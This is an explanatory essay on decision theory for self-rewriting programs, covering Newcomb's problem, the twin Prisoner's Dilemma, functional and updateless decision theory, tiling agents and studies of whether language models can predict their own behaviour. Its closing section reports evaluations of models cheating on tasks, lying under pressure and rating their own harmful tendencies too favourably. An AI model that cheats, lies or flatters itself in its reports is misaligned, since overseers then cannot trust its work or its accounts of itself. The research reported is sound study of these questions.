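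Sjölander's formula, though intended for human populations, can also be applied to a program. If the predictor will read the installed code and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and EDT does better by 980,000 − 1,000 = $979,000, which is the gain from rewriting at 11 p.m. If the predictor has already read the code, Δ is zero. If the program assigns probability t to the first case and 1 − t to the second, Δ is 0.98t, which exceeds 0.001 when t exceeds 1/980, as before.

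A policymaker can use the measure to choose which theory to promote, but it does not determine what an agent facing the boxes should do. A causal theorist could therefore accept Sjölander's result, promote EDT in a world full of code-reading predictors, and still judge that each one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

So far, the program could predict what its new code would do. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually can't predict the successor's choices, and needs some general reason to trust them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. They called agents "tiling" if their design repeats from one successor to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor.

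Suppose a program performs an act only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the act is safe. Before installing a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, it has to prove in T that whenever T proves an act safe, the act really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given act only if it can already prove that the act is safe. The program can therefore rely on its successor only for acts it could already prove safe itself.

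One partial solution is to give the first program a stronger theory. If its theory is T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can justify a successor that uses T. But that successor can't justify another one as strong as itself. We could start with ten such assumptions, each about the theory that includes the previous ones, but they would run out after ten rewrites. Each rewrite would also leave the program with a weaker theory, even though the rewrites are supposed to improve it.

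Probabilities offer another way around the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed an uncomputable system in which an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction.

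### Demski's tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues give positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves rewriting, Demski and colleagues construct another with the same outward behaviour, in which the agent only acts as if it had rewritten itself. They assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so no policy that involves rewriting can have higher expected utility than every policy that doesn't.

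The proof resembles the one Everitt and colleagues gave for realistic agents. Their proof assumed modification-independence, which ruled out a predictor who reads the installed code, but Demski's fairness assumption permits such a predictor as long as it responds only to what the agent will do. A UDT 1.1 agent can plan at 11 p.m. to take one box and then take it, so it has nothing to gain by installing new code. A causal agent with the same plan would abandon it when the boxes appeared.

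UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose acts it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time, so it does have to trust its later self, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows which attempt it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability r, pressing red has an expected payoff of 5r dollars and pressing green has one of 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. It would do better with code that always presses green.

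Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if such coordination problems are absent and several other conditions hold:

- Each rewriting changes the agent's response to a single observation and cannot trigger another rewriting.
- A rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite, given that the agent will make the new response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts this will produce.
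- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best response it could specify now.

Under these conditions, the agent gains nothing by forcing a particular response on its later self instead of leaving the choice open. It concludes this from what it knows about its procedure, without predicting what its later self will do. Proof-based agents could not trust equally strong successors in this way.

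The last condition is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present the results as preliminary sketches and regard the limits on rewriting as severe. The theorems also allow the agent to rewrite itself when it is indifferent.

Limited computing power creates a further problem for UDT. An agent that has barely begun to think may have almost arbitrary beliefs, and it is doubtful that it should honour commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it later works out unless it has a good reason not to. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if it thinks heads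 is less than 10/11 likely. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues conjecture that an agent with limited computing power could treat the results of its own thinking much like the practice tosses, but they have not yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

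## Is a shared program a common cause?

A predictor who has read a program's code can predict its act, and two copies of one program act alike. In both cases the code looks like a common cause. If the code screens off one copy's act from the other's, as the lesion screens off smoking from cancer, a program that knows its own code should learn nothing about its copy from its own act. Whether the code screens them off depends on how far the program has worked out what its code will do.

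### Two assumptions behind causal graphs

Barnett places two conditions on causal graphs. Sufficiency requires any two correlated variables to have a common cause if neither affects the other, unless they are correlated only because we selected cases by a shared effect. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes.

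Together, these conditions imply that if neither of two events affects the other, a full description of their common causes screens them off from each other. Suppose two printers print the same file. We can predict what one will print from the other's page, but the page doesn't improve our prediction once we have read the file.

Barnett states the Markov condition in terms of an agent's credences, so we can test whether a program's credences about its copy satisfy it. Joyce doesn't discuss this case. We infer the test from the two conditions.

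### Testing the assumptions on copies

Suppose a deterministic program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy that receives the same input, on hardware that never fails. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The program has read its code and knows that the copy runs the same code, but it hasn't worked out what the code will output and assigns "cooperate" a probability of 0.5.

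| Outcome | Program's credence | Credence if the code screened off the acts |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the program cooperates | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the copy cooperates | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The common causes here are the code and the input, and the program knows both. The Markov condition therefore requires the credences in the right-hand column. But a program with those credences would think it 50% likely that two runs of the same deterministic code on the same input will give different outputs. The sensible credences are in the middle column, and they violate the condition. The printers differ from the programs because reading a file reveals what a printer will print, whereas someone who reads a program's code must still do the computation to learn its output.

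*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two working calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Even an engineer who knew every circuit in both machines, but hadn't done the sum, would learn what the second will display by seeing 7336 on the first.

Sufficiency is also in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still match, although neither side got the design from the other. A defender of sufficiency could trace both machines back to the early universe, but knowing everything about the early universe wouldn't screen off one display from the other for someone who hadn't done the sum.

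Both problems disappear for a logically omniscient agent. If the program is certain that its code outputs "cooperate", it gives each act of cooperation a probability of 1 and both together a probability of 1, as independence requires. More generally, if its credence in cooperating is c, its credence that both cooperate is also c, while independence requires c². The gap is 0.25 when c is 0.5, 0.09 when c is 0.9, and zero when c is 1. Barnett assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, so the problems may not arise for the agents he has in mind. But an agent that is certain that it will cooperate cannot use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate defecting.

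Hardware faults would let it do so. Suppose that each machine has an independent 1% chance of doing the opposite of what the code outputs. An omniscient program knows that its code outputs "cooperate", so it would take its own defection as a sign of a fault in its own machine. The copy is 99% likely to cooperate either way. Defecting is therefore worth more than cooperating, at 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 against 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

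If the program instead gives its code a 50% chance of outputting "cooperate", its act has a 98.02% chance of matching the copy's. Cooperating is then worth about 1.96 and defecting about 1.04. So EDT recommends cooperating before the program has worked out its output and defecting afterwards. The recommendation changes when the program is about 99% sure that its code cooperates, because a defection would then be as likely to come from a fault as from the code.

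### What rewriting does to the correlation

After an agent rewrites its decision procedure, it runs different code from the code that a predictor or copy has. How this affects the correlation depends on what the predictor or copy does with the old code. The following cases are again inferences, with invented numbers.

Suppose a predictor reads the old code at noon and forecasts what it would do in Newcomb's problem, ignoring the possibility of a rewrite. The forecast is 99% likely to be right about the old code, and the program thinks the old code is equally likely to one-box or two-box. In the evening, the program installs new code. The probability that the million is in the box is 0.5 whatever the new code does, so installing a one-boxing procedure is worth 500,000 and installing a two-boxing procedure is worth 501,000. EDT and CDT both recommend the two-boxing procedure, because the rewrite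 has left the program's act uncorrelated with the prediction.

However, the old code also chose its replacement. If code that installs a two-boxer would probably have two-boxed itself, installing one is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so some of the correlation between the act and the box's contents remains.

A predictor can keep all of its accuracy by running the old code from the evening onwards. The simulated program chooses and installs a successor, and the predictor watches what that successor does with the boxes. The program that finally takes the boxes may share no code with the program the predictor obtained, yet the prediction can still be 99% accurate. EDT values installing a one-boxer at 990,000 and a two-boxer at 11,000. CDT treats the completed simulation as fixed and prefers the two-boxer by 1,000. The simulation would no longer reliably match the agent if the old code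 chose its successor by reading a random bit from its hardware, because the simulation couldn't reproduce the bit.

The third case is a copy that can't rewrite itself, perhaps because it runs from read-only memory. The program will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against it and gives the old code a 50% chance of cooperating:

- keeping the old code: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- installing code that always cooperates: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
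- installing code that always defects: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Even EDT now recommends installing the code that always defects, as long as the decision to install it is not evidence about what the copy will do. The more likely the copy is to cooperate, the more the program gains by no longer running the same code as the copy.

A program could also replace its code with a faster version that gives the same output for every input. The code would change, but the program's outputs would still match those of its copies and any earlier predictions. The correlation therefore depends on the function that the code computes, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs.

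### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives this function its own place in the graph. In Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, an FDT agent performs the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x its observations and V its utility. The "do" operation sets a node to a chosen value. CDT applies it to the node for the agent's physical act, while FDT, like Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt, applies it to a node for the output of the agent's decision function given P, G and x. The definition refers to itself, but this is harmless because a program can have a variable for an output it hasn't yet computed.

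With the new node, the two copies satisfy the Markov condition again. Given that the function outputs "cooperate", both copies cooperate, so neither act is further evidence about the other. Barnett compares this to Hans Reichenbach's principle of inferring a common cause from two simultaneous, correlated events. But the new node stands for a mathematical fact, which has no time or place and which nobody could physically change.

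Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between such a function and the things that compute it. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of the same function have identical results for logical reasons, even in counterfactual cases. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

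The prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function because the predictor models that function, so the expected value under FDT is 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the chance of cancer under FDT stays at 25% whether or not the agent smokes. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, while neither CDT nor the simple form of EDT recommends both.

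Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causal agent should distinguish the two problems. It would bind itself to one-box if it could do so before the prediction, but it would see no point in binding itself not to smoke.

An agent's ability to affect distant events without any signal may still seem like magic. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* traces this impression to the assumption that "you" refers to a single physical instance. The essay argues that if the algorithm runs in several places, the agent is present in all of them. This is at least a natural way to speak about a program with copies, but it doesn't tell us which machines are running the algorithm.

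### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show more exactly where the three theories differ. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how the first responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the act and another to the mechanism behind the prediction.

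EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about the decision rule and so about the prediction. CDT sets the act and cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. FDT sets the decision rule, so both the act and the prediction change with it.

A causal model of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma must also specify what counts as changing the agent's policy. If the change is to the compiled program on one machine, the twin's policy stays the same, and the shared source code is a common cause of the two policies. If the change is to how the source code compiles everywhere, the twin's policy changes too, so the graph places it downstream of the agent's policy. MacDermott and colleagues call this second kind of graph logical-causal.

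The earlier test is a problem for the common-cause graph. The agent can see the source code, and once the value of the source-code node is known, the graph treats the two policies as independent. The graph can account for the policies still matching only if the node represents something the agent doesn't yet know, such as what the code does when it runs.

MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish theories by how they treat observations. Updateless theories, like UDT, choose a decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 in the other.

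| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to the agent's physical decision rule. But it defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, since changing that rule on one machine doesn't change it on another. FDT takes one box too, and it cooperates with the twin because it uses the logical-causal graph.

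A program that rewrites itself needs a more complicated graph than any of these, with one node for the old decision rule, which selects the new one, and another for the new rule, which selects the act. The prediction depends on the first node if the predictor read only the old code, and on both nodes if the predictor simulated the whole evening.

The theories also differ in what an agent must find out before using them. An agent using EDT needs only correlations, which it can learn by watching similar agents. An agent using CDT needs to know what would happen if an outsider assigned acts at random, in a way predictors couldn't foresee, and one using updateless CDT needs to know the same about decision rules. A programmer could test decision rules this way by installing random ones in copies of a program. MacDermott and colleagues know of no comparable experiment for FDT, which requires knowing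 what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out this dependence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

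Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem covers FDT, because Joyce leaves open which kind of supposition an agent should use and FDT just supplies another kind. Schwarz doubts this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his reasons is that supposing a function has a different output from its actual one means supposing a contradiction, and no probability function can give a contradiction probability 1.

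Schwarz also raises an objection based on blackmail. To evaluate refusing to pay, an FDT agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing. Under this supposition, the blackmailer probably never makes the threat, so the agent probably never refuses anything. Joyce's theorem, however, requires an act to be certain under the supposition of that act. An agent could avoid this objection, but not the problem of impossible outputs, by supposing policies such as "refuse if threatened". Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formulate FDT in terms of policies.

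Yudkowsky and Soares regard that problem as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. Schwarz replies that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions.

The example of the conjecture fits a program that hasn't yet worked out its own output, because such a program can treat both outputs as possible. But this ignorance also made the copies violate the Markov condition, and it conflicts with the logical omniscience that Joyce's axioms assume. An agent that can make FDT's suppositions therefore doesn't meet Joyce's requirements and needs a different theorem.

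Schwarz and Barnett both suggest supposing something that could have been true, such as "I am the kind of agent that takes one box". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They object that the agent would also have to imagine every predictor of its actual function making predictions about the new one, which raises the same problem. A program that can rewrite itself should distinguish between supposing that it used a different function and installing one. Installing one is physically possible, but it doesn't change predictions that others have already made from the old function.

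FDT can also connect an agent to people it has no influence over. In Schwarz's example, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. To use invented numbers, suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0, and there is a 90% chance that your father followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would have only a 10% chance of existing, so FDT values remaining childless at 0.1 × 10 = 1. It therefore recommends having children, which it values at 4. CDT recommends remaining childless, which it values at 10.

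A reader of Schwarz's post replied that a family could never have begun if every generation existed only because the previous one followed FDT. Schwarz answered that the example needs only a significant probability, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls some of his criticisms unfair and others plainly wrong.

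Schwarz would rather build cooperative agents by changing what they want. Suppose each twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other twin does, so CDT recommends it. This keeps Joyce's framework intact, but such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

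### When do two programs compute the same function?

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours displays one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculators compute different functions. If it means "positive", they compute the same function in different notation. Nothing in the machine determines which interpretation is correct. On most accounts of computation, one physical process also implements many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, an FDT agent might have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

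The choice of notation doesn't matter for predicting one calculator from the other. Someone who knows how both work and sees −7336 on the foreign display can infer that ours shows 7336. But if two machines count as connected whenever we can work out one's output from the other's, the connection depends on what we can infer. It then becomes hard to explain why FDT should ignore other reliable correlations, as it does in the smoking lesion case. Relying more on inference to avoid MacAskill's objection therefore brings FDT closer to EDT.

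MacAskill also points out that predictors needn't model anyone's code. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they come from. FDT would probably treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, though recommending one-boxing was supposed to be part of its appeal. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this result.

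The boundary between the two kinds of predictor may also be arbitrary. MacAskill imagines a physical process that inclines people to one-box and also puts money in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing here, but one-boxing if an agent observes the process and fills the box accordingly. If we replace that agent with simpler and simpler ones until the process fills the box directly, at some point a tiny change would reverse FDT's advice.

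In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent chooses between two boxes. The left box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will burn it to death. The right box costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of the agent took the right one, and such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the agent's function chose left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill considers this absurd, since the agent knows that the bomb is there.

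Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the probabilities before the agent sees the bomb. By that standard, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time. Another commenter points out that the agent may be the simulation, if the simulation also saw a bomb. An agent that cared only about its own survival would still choose the right box, since its choice matters to it only if it is real. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which copy is "me". The commenter thinks this is a problem for people but not for AI systems, because designers can choose what an AI system values.

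Demski also says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He adds that EDT has serious problems of its own with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. We can't tell from either point when two programs compute the same function.

### Random sampling and different prompts

Many programs don't match their copies exactly. MIRI suggests that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control" and that this control should drop sharply as the correlation weakens, but it has no formula for the drop. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If m is the probability of a match, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 0.75.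 In their example m is 0.8, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

Instances of a language model can fall below that threshold even though they share all their code and data, because a language model usually assigns probabilities to possible outputs and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose two instances receive the same prompt, and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing whichever act the model favours. They match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If an instance doesn't know which act the model favours and thinks both equally likely, its own act is good evidence of what the other will do, and EDT recommends cooperating. The probability of a match reaches 0.75 only if each instance chooses the favoured act at least about 85% of the time.

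If an instance knows that the model cooperates 90% of the time, the Markov condition holds. The shared policy is a common cause, and knowing it screens off the two random choices. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so EDT recommends defecting. An agent that could choose the policy for both instances would see things differently. If both cooperate with probability q, the expected payoff of each is

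2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q

The best policy is therefore always to cooperate.

Different prompts also weaken the match, because the two instances then compute the same function on different inputs and their outputs need not agree. Suppose rewording the prompt leaves an 85% chance that the model favours the same act in both cases. Without random sampling, the instances would match 85% of the time, which is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. With the 90% sampling rule as well, they match with probability 0.85 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.724, and EDT recommends defecting. Giving both instances the same prompt and the same random seed, on hardware that computes identically, would make them deterministic copies again.

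## How much does a software agent know about itself?

EDT and CDT disagree about the smoking lesion because the agent doesn't know whether it has the lesion. Few agents can check directly, but an agent may be able to notice the desires that the lesion produces. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT and CDT recommend the same acts to an agent that notices these desires. If he is right, an agent that knows itself well doesn't have to choose between evidential and causal supposition.

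### The tickle defence

Philosophers call Eells's argument the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that a smoker might feel before deciding. In the earlier example, half of all people have the lesion, and the chance of cancer is 40% for smokers and 10% for abstainers. Suppose that the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Seven in eight people with the lesion have the craving, as do one in eight people without the lesion. Of the people with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of the people without it. These figures reproduce the earlier ones. Suppose also that smoking is worth 1 to anyone and cancer is worth −10.

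| What the agent knows | Chance of cancer if it smokes | Chance of cancer if it abstains | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its craving | 40% | 10% | −3 | −1 |
| It has the craving | 43.75% | 43.75% | −3.375 | −4.375 |
| It lacks the craving | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.375 | −0.625 |

The craving is bad news because it means the agent probably has the lesion. But once the agent has noticed the craving, smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT ranks smoking above abstaining by 1, as CDT always did. Eells's evidential argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem works the same way, with the agent's beliefs and desires in place of the craving.

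The defence assumes that the agent knows its beliefs and desires accurately, that the common cause affects its choice only through those beliefs and desires, and that the agent turns them into acts by a fixed procedure it understands.

Small errors in introspection can undo the result. Suppose that the agent's impression of whether it has the craving is right 90% of the time, and that its choice depends on the craving itself, not on the impression. An agent that thinks it has the craving then has a 43% chance of cancer if it smokes and a 25% chance if it abstains, because abstaining suggests that the impression was wrong. The expected utility under EDT is about −3.3 for smoking and −2.5 for abstaining, so EDT again recommends abstaining. With these numbers, introspection has to be right more than 96% of the time for EDT to give the same recommendation as CDT.

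A common cause can also influence an agent's action without working through its beliefs or desires. In MIRI's cosmic ray example, damaged circuits send the agent down the right-hand path regardless of what it wants. An evidential agent with perfect knowledge of its goals could still treat a right turn as a sign of damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. David Lewis pointed out that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that decision theory should apply to them too. Paul Horwich argued that even an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires may doubt that it chooses by maximising expected utility. Its choice would then be evidence about how it chooses, and so about the prediction.

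Eells responded with a version in which the agent learns from its own deliberation as it goes along. Simon Huttegger developed this idea in 2023 using Skyrms's model of deliberation, but noted that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Howard Sobel objected that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons.

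A conventional program seems able to satisfy the first assumption, since it can store its utility function in a file and read it exactly. But knowing its goals accurately may not be enough, because a predictor can know how the program will act on them.

### Reading code and knowing what it will do

A program can have a complete copy of its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 implies that we can write a program to do any computation we like on its own source code.

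Working out what the code will do is harder. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program. The same argument rules out a general predictor of choices, because a program could run the predictor on itself to find out how many boxes it will take and then take the other number.

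Turing's theorem rules out a prediction method that works for every program, but a program can still predict itself in particular cases. If the first line of its code is "take one box and stop", the program can predict its action from that line. A program that must answer within a second always stops, so an outsider can learn its answer by running it.

A program can't predict its own decision by running a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to run the prediction step too. Suppose the whole run takes T seconds, and everything except the prediction takes 0.1 seconds. The prediction includes a whole run, so it takes at least T seconds. T must then be at least T + 0.1, which is impossible. A faster processor doesn't help, although the program might find a shortcut, such as a short proof about its code.

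An outside predictor with a fast computer can therefore be in the position Huttegger described. Suppose a program has read its utilities and all its code, but has established only that it is 70% likely to one-box. The predictor has run the code and is right 99% of the time. Given one-boxing, the million is still 99% likely, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. If the predictor had relied only on the same 70% estimate, the million would be equally likely whichever act the program performed, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. The tickle defence thus requires the program to know as much about its decision as the predictor does. But a program that knew the result of the predictor's run would be certain of its act, and EDT would then have no ordinary probabilities conditional on the other act.

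Rewriting can also make a correct self-description out of date. If a program works out that its code one-boxes and then installs new code, its conclusion may no longer be true. It can analyse the new code, so this is not a limit in principle, but it has to repeat the analysis after every change. Until it finishes, it may act on beliefs about its old code.

### Original, copy or simulation

A program can know its code and its goals and still not know which running instance it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a proposition such as "I take one box" needs a "centred world", which describes the world and also specifies who the agent is, and where and when it is deciding. For example, if a program is simulated at noon and run for real at midnight, it could know the complete history of the world and still not know which of the two it is. To represent that uncertainty in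 Joyce's framework, we would have to add centred propositions to the algebra.

The doubt can change what CDT recommends. The following calculation is an inference. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact simulation of the program, shows it simulated boxes, and puts the million in the real box if the simulation takes one box. Let s be the program's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that both instances want the real program to have as much money as possible. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. In reality, it forgoes $1,000. So the causal advantage of one-boxing is

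1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever s is above 1/1001. If the program thinks it is equally likely to be either instance, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, and CDT recommends it without the program having to rewrite its decision procedure.

The result depends on the program's desires. If each instance wants only money for itself, and simulated money is worthless, one-boxing gains nothing in the simulation and loses $1,000 in reality, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The result also depends on the predictor's method, because a predictor who proves a theorem about the code rather than running it never creates a second instance.

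If the original and the simulation receive exactly the same input, the program can't tell which one it is, because any test it runs on itself gives the same result in both. Actual simulations rarely match the original's input exactly. A program might notice that its clock is wrong or that websites it knows well have disappeared, so in practice its uncertainty depends on how carefully the simulation was built.

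### Can language models predict their own behaviour?

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Researchers therefore test its self-knowledge by comparing what it says about itself with what it does. They look for privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as a way of knowing one's own states that differs from how others know them.

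An accurate self-report is not sufficient evidence of self-knowledge. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Later tests indicated that the model relied on surface features of the sentence, which any reader could use.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of an outside observer. They trained a model on examples of its own behaviour to answer questions such as what the second character of its response would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

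Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. The new training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4o's self-knowledge partly kept up with the change, which is encouraging for an agent that rewrites itself.

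Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then work out the requested property of that answer. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story. Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared for some simple behaviours. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer under questioning with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

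*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) questions the comparison between two very different models, since a model might predict itself better than another model can simply because the two process text differently. The researchers asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model could introspect, its answers should track its own probabilities better than they track those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. They found no such advantage. But they did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't show that Binder's trained models lacked privileged access.

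Predicting a single answer is also easier than predicting a general tendency. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their tendencies, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In one, the researchers challenged a model's correct answers in various academic subjects and recorded how often it gave way in each. They then asked models to predict these rates and measured the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

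| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

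The models' self-reports contained some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models differed from one another. Three frontier systems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not give detectably better self-reports than smaller models, though Blandfort and Pawar caution that their data can't exclude a small improvement. Models also described themselves too favourably. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

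Training the models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions about that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour itself. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because a model trained once on its record partly describes how it behaved before the training. In principle, researchers could measure the new behaviour and train again until prediction and behaviour agreed, but there is no guarantee that they ever would.

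These results seem less encouraging than Binder's, but the two studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can represent its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, but that no single run represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. An agent choosing a policy, or deciding whether to replace its decision procedure, needs the second kind of knowledge.

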